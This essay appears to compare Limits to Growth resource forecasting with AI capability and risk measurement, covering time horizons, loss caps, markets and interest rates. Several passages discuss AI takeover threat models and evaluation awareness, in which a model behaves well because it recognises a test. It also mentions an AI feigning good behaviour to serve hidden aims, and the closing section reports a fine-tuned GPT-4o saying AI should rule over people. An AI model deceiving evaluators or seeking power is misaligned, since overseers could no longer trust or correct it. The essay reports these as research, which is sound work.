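Tin reserves are about the same as in 1972, although miners have since extracted nearly three times that amount. Mining companies have little reason to pay for drilling to prove ore they won't dig for forty years. The index, which estimates how many years reserves would last at a given rate of use, therefore tends to stay within a few decades regardless of how much ore is in the ground.

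*The Limits to Growth* projected that copper reserves would last 21 years if use grew by 4.6 percent a year. Mine output grew by about 2.5 percent a year, but slower growth alone would have extended the 21 years only to 26. The bigger error was underestimating the stock. The metal mined since 1972 plus remaining reserves comes to nearly six times the 1972 reserve figure for copper, about fifteen times for gold and about four times for tin. The book allowed for this by repeating its calculation with reserves five times as large. Five was a reasonable guess, but no single multiplier would have suited all three metals.

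Ore is still finite. Much of the growth in copper reserves came from poorer deposits, where copper costs more per tonne to produce. Higher costs are how depletion causes harm in World3, yet the reserve index can stay flat while they rise. Resource estimates are a better guide to the long run, but much less certain. The Geological Survey put identified copper at 2.1 billion tonnes as of 2015 and statistically estimated that another 3.5 billion tonnes were undiscovered. Together these would last about 240 years at today's output, or 78 if output grew by 2.5 percent a year.

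People can measure depletion by counting the tonnes mined, but the argument from a finite stock also requires knowing the total stock, which they cannot measure.

### World3 against later data

World3 combines all minerals and fuels into one stock, set at 250 years of use at the 1970 rate. Measuring that stock would require adding tonnes of copper to barrels of oil, and the result would depend on the weight given to each. Its pollution index expresses the level of an unspecified mixture of pollutants relative to its 1970 level, so comparing the index with data requires choosing a real pollutant as a proxy.

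Carbon dioxide is the usual measure of pollution, but the size of its increase depends on the baseline. Its concentration in the air rose about 30 percent, from about 325 parts per million in 1970 to about 425 in 2024. Over the same period, the excess above the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million more than tripled.

In 2008, the Australian researcher Graham Turner made the first full comparison of three scenarios from the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* with data up to 2000. He updated it in 2012 and 2014. He used fossil fuels to represent non-renewable resources and carbon dioxide to represent pollution. "Business as usual" was the book's standard run. "Comprehensive technology" added improvements such as cleaner production and higher farm yields, and "stabilized world" combined such technology with smaller families and a deliberate limit on industry. Turner found that the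 data matched business as usual much better than the other two.

Gaya Herrington, who was then called Branderhorst, repeated the exercise with data available in 2019 and the 2004 version of the model. Her journal article of 2021 grew out of a master's thesis, Branderhorst (2020), *Update to Limits to Growth*. She added a fourth scenario, "business as usual 2", which doubles the initial resources and ends in a pollution collapse. For pollution she used plastic as well as carbon dioxide, and for resources she used metals and high and low expert estimates of fossil fuels. Food was calories per person, services were spending on health and education, and industrial output was investment in fixed capital and an index of production. One of her measures of fit was

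√(average of (model − data)²) / average of the data,

so a value of 0.1 means that the model typically misses by about a tenth of the variable's average.

All four scenarios fitted the data well. Business as usual 2 and comprehensive technology fitted best, and stabilized world fitted worst. Business as usual 2 ends in collapse and comprehensive technology in a moderate decline, but Branderhorst could not tell which scenario the world was following, because for several variables the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020.

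The two business-as-usual runs differ only in the size of the initial resource stock, which barely affects anything in World3 until about half of it is gone, so the runs are nearly identical until then. If use has grown at 4 percent a year for a long time, cumulative use doubles about every seventeen years, and the second half of the stock lasts only about that long. The data can therefore start to distinguish the two scenarios only about seventeen years before the smaller stock would run out. The other two scenarios also share the same past until the modeller switches on new technology or policies, and delays in the model then postpone the results.

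A close fit before the turning point is therefore evidence that the world kept growing roughly as World3 assumed. The model's critics doubted the decline, and few of them had doubted the growth. Extending the trends of the 1960s would also have matched much of the data so far.

The 2004 version has a further advantage, because the team had already recalibrated World3 in 1992 to the two decades since the first book, so part of its agreement with the data was built in. In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (Club of Rome, 2021), her summary of the results, Herrington writes that she knows of no other model that has forecast so accurately several decades ahead. Yet in her thesis she excuses World3's sensitivity to small changes in its numbers by saying that the team did not intend it to be predictive. If that excuses the model's missed dates, its matched trends shouldn't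 count for much in its favour.

Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of Limits to Growth*, searched for the settings of the World3 model that best matched the data. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed in the coming decade, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than in the original. This result counters the suspicion that carelessly chosen numbers caused the collapse, but not objections to the model's equations, which the recalibration left unchanged.

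### How METR measures a time horizon

AI has no stock to measure, but it has a widely cited trend in METR's time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

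*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time that a task takes a person, *p* is the agent's chance of success, *k* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the horizon, the task length at which *p* is 50 percent. If *k* were 1, the agent would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as the horizon.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares the AI with a newcomer to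 the project, and someone who already knows the code would often be much quicker.

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the longest was then about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

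Their post also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because the old tasks were becoming too easy for models. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures left to show where its success rate drops to half. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, it would take thirteen months for horizons to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end. Two months later, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. New tasks help, but two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, and those tasks may also be too easy for the next model.

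The trend is nevertheless more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. With a 3.6-month doubling time, such an error would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

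Two increases in the time horizon by the same factor can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling of the horizon could hide an acceleration or slowdown in ability.

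The most serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. METR's older tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, works best on such tasks. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

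Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues against extrapolation using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside those companies. At 80 percent success, horizons that others had estimated from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would put them only about eighteen months behind the tests. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the tests will be a poor guide to when AI can replace researchers. Four months is a short record, and so far the criticism applies more to extrapolations than to METR's own measurements.

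### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't rely on human times. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, and their scores show how much harder the second is, so the index can compare an old model that took only the first with a new one that took only the second. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

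where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

The predictions depend on *C* and *D* only through the difference between them, and stretching the whole scale doesn't change the predictions if *a* shrinks to match. Epoch AI therefore had to fix the scale by convention. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and a medium-effort version of GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which put it 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

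Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. On any given benchmark, a ten-point gain on Epoch AI's index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, wherever on the scale it falls. But the same improvement in test answers could matter very little in one range and a great deal in another. Someone who wants to know whether AI is approaching a dangerous threshold needs to know in which range the improvement matters a great deal.

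The choice of tests also affects the trend. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

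### The same arithmetic for chromium and for AI

With use growing at 2.6 percent a year, the depletion formula gave chromium 95 years, and five times the reserves added only 59 more.

For AI, suppose that the horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and ask when it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The answer is

3.6 × log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 9.5 months.

A target five times as long, about five months of work, adds 3.6 × log₂ 5, or about 8.4 months.

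Multiplying the target by five adds a little over two doublings to the AI forecast and slightly less to the chromium forecast, because chromium reserves start to drain at once. Two doublings take more than fifty years at the growth rate of chromium use and about seven months at the growth rate of AI capability. Both forecasts also depend heavily on the growth rate. If chromium use grew by only 1.3 percent a year, the original reserves would last more than 140 years. At the older seven-month doubling time, AI would take about eighteen months to reach 167 hours. The objection that AI is very far from doing a month's work is weak unless the trend is about to slow.

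But the two calculations end in different kinds of events. If the assumptions about chromium hold, the deposits will be empty after 95 years, and anyone who needs chromium will have to recycle it or find a substitute. Passing 167 hours only means that a model completes month-long tasks half the time. That does not in itself make anyone worse off, and an obedient system could have the same time horizon as a treacherous one.

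Time horizons and Epoch AI's index measure AI capability, which is a driver of the risk. The takeover version of the forecast depends on highly capable AI, so rapid growth brings that condition closer, while a stall lasting decades would be good evidence against an early takeover. But neither measure provides evidence about whether a system will be misaligned and its developers will fail to notice. Greater capability could even lower the risk for a while if people use capable models to find faults in other models.

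Scientists can often observe each step from pollution to harm. They can measure the amount of a chemical that factories release, the amount that reaches people's blood, and the number of people who fall ill, and then check whether the three rise and fall together. For an AI takeover, they have good measurements of AI capability, but no takeover has occurred for them to study. They can also test how often models pursue aims that nobody gave them, although a good result is harder to trust if a model recognizes that it may be undergoing a test, which is called evaluation awareness.

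The gradual version is closer to the pollution case. Statistical offices already track workers' share of national income, and governments know how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. If AI made people unnecessary to the institutions that serve them, these figures should start to fall before the damage became irreversible, but they might not fall early enough to prevent it. In World3, the most important measurements, food per person and the death rate, keep improving until shortly before the decline.

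Outsiders also depend on interested parties for much of the evidence. Oil-producing states have had reasons to overstate their reserves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed turning one such internal measurement into a shared limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of an AI model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should track how well it predicts. The usual measure is the loss. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *N* word fragments, then

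loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

and perplexity is e^loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) on OpenAI's unpublished code, and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). The chief scientist proposes that companies agree not to go below a set loss until they reach a particular milestone in their ability to monitor AI behaviour.

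Loss doesn't saturate as a set of tasks does, because there is nearly always some text that a model could predict better, and it needs no human baselines. It also revealed a recent acceleration that public tests had not made so clear. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

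Some of this could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text and that the philosopher Toby Ord found the shape of the curve suspicious. One worry is that newer models train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback is that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly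 the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. If that capability scale is comparable to Epoch AI's, the gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

OpenAI's own figures show the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If the companies had agreed in 2023 to stop pretraining at a loss slightly below GPT-4's, most of the progress up to the end of 2025 could have happened without breaking the agreement.

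In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. He used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. On these figures, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The result held whether he measured loss on code or on other text, which weakens the worry about code, at least for these models. Ivanov cautions that the leading companies' models may behave differently, especially once a cap is in force.

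A cap on loss would probably speed up progress at a fixed loss, as Kaplan fears. The 6.9 points come from a period when companies were free to spend on pretraining. Under a cap, they would probably put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path. The cap could then resemble a limit on one pollutant that leads factories to switch to another. Companies could also cheat. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, but it could be as capable as any other. And since each company measures loss on its own code, a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Kaplan's answer includes independent evaluators working inside the companies.

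A common test on shared text would solve the last problem but not the one Yudkowsky raised in response to OpenAI's graph, which is that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People learned only afterwards that models would solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) similarly had to guess how pollution would affect people. Climate negotiators today can draw on decades of research connecting carbon dioxide to temperature. A limit on loss for AI would need a generous margin, because people may discover the loss at which a model becomes dangerous only after a model has passed it.

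As Kaplan describes the proposal, the limits would draw on other measurements besides loss, which some of these criticisms overlook. Companies could cross each limit after improving their ability to understand and monitor their models. This condition is the only part of the proposal directly concerned with whether an AI is safe. It is much harder to specify than a loss of 0.76, because the companies would have to agree on what counts as adequate monitoring and how to tell whether a company had achieved it.

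## Prices, bets and the corrections that markets make

When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a financial reason to find more of it, recycle it or use something else, so nobody has to negotiate a limit. Many economists think that *The Limits to Growth* (1972) badly underrated this process. But rising prices do little about pollution, and AI risk looks more like pollution than like a copper shortage.

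### How scarcity pays for its own remedies

When the price of a metal rises, mining companies drill for new deposits and work poorer ones that used to lose money. Scrap dealers collect metal that wasn't worth sorting before, and manufacturers redesign their products to use less of it. None of these people needs to know how much ore remains. *Limits of Limits to Growth*, More's hostile essay on the book, gives the example of shipbuilding. People had worried since the 1500s that timber would run out, and builders eventually switched to iron and steel.

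Prices can also rise before a shortage arrives, because the owner of a mine can choose to wait. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling reasoned that owners will be indifferent between selling ore now and selling it later only if the profit on each tonne grows at the rate of interest. If *p* is the price, *c* the cost of extraction and *r* the interest rate, Hotelling's rule is

*p*(*t*) − *c* = (*p*(0) − *c*) × e^(*rt*)

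Under Hotelling's rule, at 3 percent interest, the profit on a tonne would double about every 23 years and grow about 37-fold in 120 years. Metal prices have not risen this way. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) followed five metals from 1900 and found that, after inflation, most cost about as much now as they did then, although the world produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The rule in this form assumes a known stock and a constant cost of extraction, but new deposits and better methods have repeatedly violated both assumptions.

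This is good evidence that metals have not become scarcer in any way buyers would notice, but weaker evidence about how much is left in the ground. Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus’s Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* points out that a commodity's price depends on what investors believe about its scarcity. If they all wrongly thought a metal was plentiful, it would stay cheap until they found out.

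More's claim that World3 made no mention of economics or innovation is unfair to the book, whose fourth chapter is about technology. In one run, Meadows and colleagues assumed that nuclear power would double the usable reserves, and that recycling and substitution would cut the new material needed for each unit of industrial output to a quarter. Resources stopped being the problem, and pollution ended growth instead. The team had considered substitution and thought it would move the limit somewhere else. This doesn't fully answer the economists, because the cut to a quarter was one of the single-step improvements that Kneese and Ridker had objected to, whereas a price can keep rising until enough people respond.

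### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to bet that raw materials would become more expensive. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They took an imaginary basket containing $200 worth of each metal and agreed to compare its price in September 1990, adjusted for inflation, with the original $1,000. If the basket cost more, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

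The result covers only one decade, so it is weak evidence that resources are not running out, though people often cite it as proof. The price of tin, for example, fell by more than 60 percent partly because an international agreement that had propped it up collapsed in 1985. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5 percent, and 59 percent of the 83 twenty-five-year periods. The decade he bet on was one of the fifteen worst for him. *Better lucky than good* (2022) likewise found that, with a carefully chosen basket, Ehrlich should win more often than not.

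Our World in Data treated each metal in each calendar decade as a separate bet and found that the two men would have split the wins about evenly. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because a basket can favour Ehrlich even when the separate bets are tied. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, each man wins one bet, but a basket with equal money in both gains 25 percent, so Ehrlich wins it. Prices that swing without a trend therefore tend to favour him in a basket bet. The 98 periods also overlap heavily, so they amount to only about ten independent tests. Simon was lucky in his decade, but Ehrlich's better record in other decades isn't evidence of growing scarcity.

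The two men never agreed on a second bet. In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on fifteen environmental trends, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but Simon refused. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he wanted to bet on life expectancy, food supply and other "measures of actual welfare, rather than intermediate conditions", and he would have won those bets. Each man wanted to bet on the part of the argument where he was strongest. Ehrlich had already called metal prices a minor point, and The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes him as worrying most about "the declining capacity of our planet to buffer itself against human impacts".

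### Why prices do not correct pollution

Nobody owns the planet's capacity to absorb waste, so nobody charges for using it up. A factory pays more when its ore becomes scarce, but it pays nothing extra when its smoke makes people ill. Those people bear the cost, which economists call an externality because it falls on people outside the sale.

Refiners added lead to petrol, for example, because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. Drivers got smoother engines, but everyone near a road breathed in the lead, and that harm did not raise the price of leaded petrol. In the 1970s American regulators limited the lead in petrol and set exhaust standards that carmakers met with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by about half, and the average amount in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent. Once the law gave refiners a reason to look for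 other ways to stop the knocking, they found them, much as Simon would have expected.

The regulators had some advantages. They could measure lead in petrol and in blood, they knew who was adding it to the petrol, and a mistake in setting the limit would not have killed everyone.

### Which half AI risk resembles

Some of what AI companies need behaves like copper. Chips, electricity and borrowed money become more expensive when they are scarce, and the higher prices attract more supply. But companies don't buy safety margins, so no price rises when those margins shrink. If a developer cuts a month of testing, it saves money and reaches customers sooner, while people who had no say in the decision bear part of any added danger.

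Competition makes this worse. A company that expects its rivals to press ahead has less reason to slow down, because its own restraint would reduce the total risk only slightly. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the rush for energy and computing power: "everybody's going to race". He was talking about investment, though, and companies can race to build data centres without skimping on tests.

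*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates numerically how much existential risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. It concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even under fairly conservative assumptions. The results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. They also depend on which scenarios are included, so someone who thinks an AI takeover is nearly impossible could reject the conclusion without disputing the calculation.

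The parallel with pollution is inexact because a factory owner can live upwind of the smoke, while AI developers would die along with everyone else in an extinction. If they believe in the danger, they have a strong personal reason to be careful. They still have less reason than the public does, because they would collect far more of the profit from success.

There is also a serious case that markets already reward safety. Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or lies about its work, and a company that can't control its products will lose business. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them. Lawsuits have also had an effect. After families sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over harm to teenagers, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots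 in November 2025. It agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026.

Insurers have also begun to react. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use new standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A business without cover has to carry the risk itself or find a specialist insurer, which may insist on an inspection. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, sells cover for AI agents and audits them against its own safety standard.

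These pressures are real, and some of the research funded because of them probably helps with misalignment, since an agent that ignores instructions will annoy its buyer long before it endangers anyone else. But in each case somebody noticed the harm and could trace it to a product. In the takeover version of the AI forecast, a system might behave well for years because good behaviour serves its aims, and its customers would have no reason to complain. In the gradual version, every customer gets what they paid for, and the harm comes from millions of purchases combined, as it does with car exhaust.

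Liability also weakens as the possible damage grows. Suppose releasing an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $100 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, its shareholders cannot lose more than that, so their expected cost is only $5 billion, and they would gain from the release if it brought in more. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay for the worst cases, and nobody would be alive to claim compensation after human extinction.

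Ordinary commercial pressure will therefore correct much of the danger from AI if most of that danger shows up early, as small failures that customers notice. If little of it does, AI will need rules closer to those on lead, and regulators will have to write them without an equivalent of the blood test for lead.

### What interest rates might reveal

Even if markets don't reduce the risk, their prices might show how seriously investors take it. AI companies' share prices are hard to interpret this way. An investor who expects AI to make everyone rich may buy the shares, while one who expects extinction may see no reason to, and the company that matters most may not be publicly traded. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking instead at the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

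Their argument starts from how people spread spending over their lives. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has little reason to save today, and neither has someone who expects to be dead. Either way people save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge more. In its simplest form, the relationship is

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and *ρ* measures how much less they care about the future than about the present. A yearly risk of extinction raises *ρ*. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1 percent, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent.

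To test the part about growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of about half a point. Even that average would imply rates of around 15 percent if people expected growth of 30 percent. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

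The evidence on death is more indirect. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People seem to invest less when they expect to die sooner, but it is less clear that they would react the same way to a disputed forecast that everyone will die.

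In January 2023, when real rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. This holds against someone who was confident of early extinction, but has much less force against modest forecasts. If investors give extinction a probability *p* within the *h* years before a bond matures, and nothing else changes, the bond's yearly yield rises by

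−ln(1 − *p*) / *h*

A 10 percent chance of catastrophe before a thirty-year bond matures adds only about 0.35 percentage points to its yield, and even a 50 percent chance adds only 2.3. For a ten-year bond, a 50 percent chance would add 6.9 points, which would be obvious. So low rates in 2023 were good evidence that investors did not expect to die within ten years, but they could not show whether investors took a one-in-ten risk seriously, because ordinary economic news can move yields by as much.

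High interest rates would also be hard to interpret, because rates rise whether investors expect an economic boom or extinction.

### What bond markets have done since

Real rates are no longer low. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that the real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was about 3 percent, close to its highest in 18 years. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, confirmed in September that the rise in ten-year yields since February had come mostly from real rates rather than expected inflation.

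The theory would gain support if AI explained the rise in yields. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank who thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom. But Robertson's analysts also point to the large supply of bonds for sale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had already borrowed almost $220 billion through bonds in 2026, double the total for 2025, while governments were running large deficits. A company that borrows to build data centres is betting on profits from AI, which doesn't suggest that anyone has stopped saving because they expect to die.

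Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for high long-term interest rates. AI shares fell sharply in November, when investors feared tighter rules on data centres. Brooks argues that long-term rates should have fallen too if AI had been holding them up, but the rate that investors expected on ten-year loans starting ten years later didn't fall. In October, however, Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, had described the ten-year yield dropping 0.09 percentage points in a day during an AI scare, despite bad news on inflation. One week of trading isn't enough to show whether AI is holding up long-term rates.

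*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. In the simple theory, news of faster progress should raise yields, but they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, while yields barely moved around the other 13. The pattern held when the researchers dropped any one release, but it lost statistical significance when they dropped certain groups of two or three.

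In the simplest model, these falls mean that each release made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. The second explanation is hard to believe. It would mean that the yearly chance investors assigned to such an outcome fell by a total of 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases, so it must have been at least 2.9 percent in 2022. At that rate, the chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years would have been nearly 60 percent.

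A better explanation may be that the gains from AI will be unequal. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. AI makes shareholders rich, but people who depend on wages and hold safe bonds expect to become poorer, so they save more. Other economists suggest that AI profits go to wealthy households, which save most of what they gain, or that faster growth would make government debt safer. Any of these could cancel the effect Chow and colleagues were looking for.

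Their formula for growth assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people once they are richer, which they acknowledge is another weakness. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that reverses ageing, people might save more to afford them. In that case the prospect of a boom wouldn't raise rates, though the prospect of extinction still would.

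### Why a bet on extinction cannot pay out

Ehrlich and Simon could settle their bet in 1990 because both were alive and metals still had prices. Nobody can collect on a correct forecast of human extinction. Chow and colleagues write that extinction would make the return on both stocks and bonds −100 percent. An investor who is sure of extinction can't buy any asset that will be worth something afterwards, so well-informed traders can't directly correct a wrong price by making money from it, as they usually do.

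A pessimist can still bet by taking the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5 percent real interest. Suppose a borrower would pay at most 2 percent if there were no risk of extinction. The loan is worth taking only if that borrower puts the chance of extinction before 2030 above about 35 percent. Someone with the same preferences who put the chance at 10 percent would turn the loan down despite being alarmed about AI.

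Interest rates are supposed to reflect millions of decisions like this one, but few people can borrow much without collateral, and few would want to. People who might help prevent a danger would not obviously respond to it by spending money on holidays. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of human extinction also still has reason to save for retirement, because they see a 70 percent chance that humanity survives.

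A trader who thinks that real rates are too low can bet on a rise and profit if other investors become frightened while markets are still open. A gradual loss of human control might leave years for that to happen, whereas a sudden takeover could leave no time at all.

Bets on AI capability are much easier to settle than bets on AI catastrophe. Two people can bet on next year's time horizon as easily as on the price of tin, and the loser will be able to pay. But Simon would have called a time horizon an intermediate condition, and it doesn't measure safety.

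## Experiments on AI systems that can recognise a test

Researchers can study safety directly by giving an AI model an opportunity to do harm and counting how often the model takes it. Because the model is a file, its developer can copy it, change one line of its instructions or a small part of its training, and compare thousands of runs. Resource forecasters have never been able to do anything equivalent. There is only one Earth, so anyone who wanted to know what would happen with twice as much ore could only run the World3 simulation again.

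If a model misbehaves with probability *q* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls below 5 percent once *q* exceeds about 3/*n*. So 3,000 runs without misbehaviour are good evidence that the model misbehaves less than once in a thousand runs. This conclusion holds only for situations like those in the test, and it fails if the model behaves well because of something all 3,000 runs have in common, such as signs that they are tests.

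### Misbehaviour under controlled conditions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that answered requests for code with insecure code and no warning. Although the examples concerned only programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should rule over people. The original model gave none. Another copy, trained on the same insecure code but with requests that stated a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, showed no such effect.

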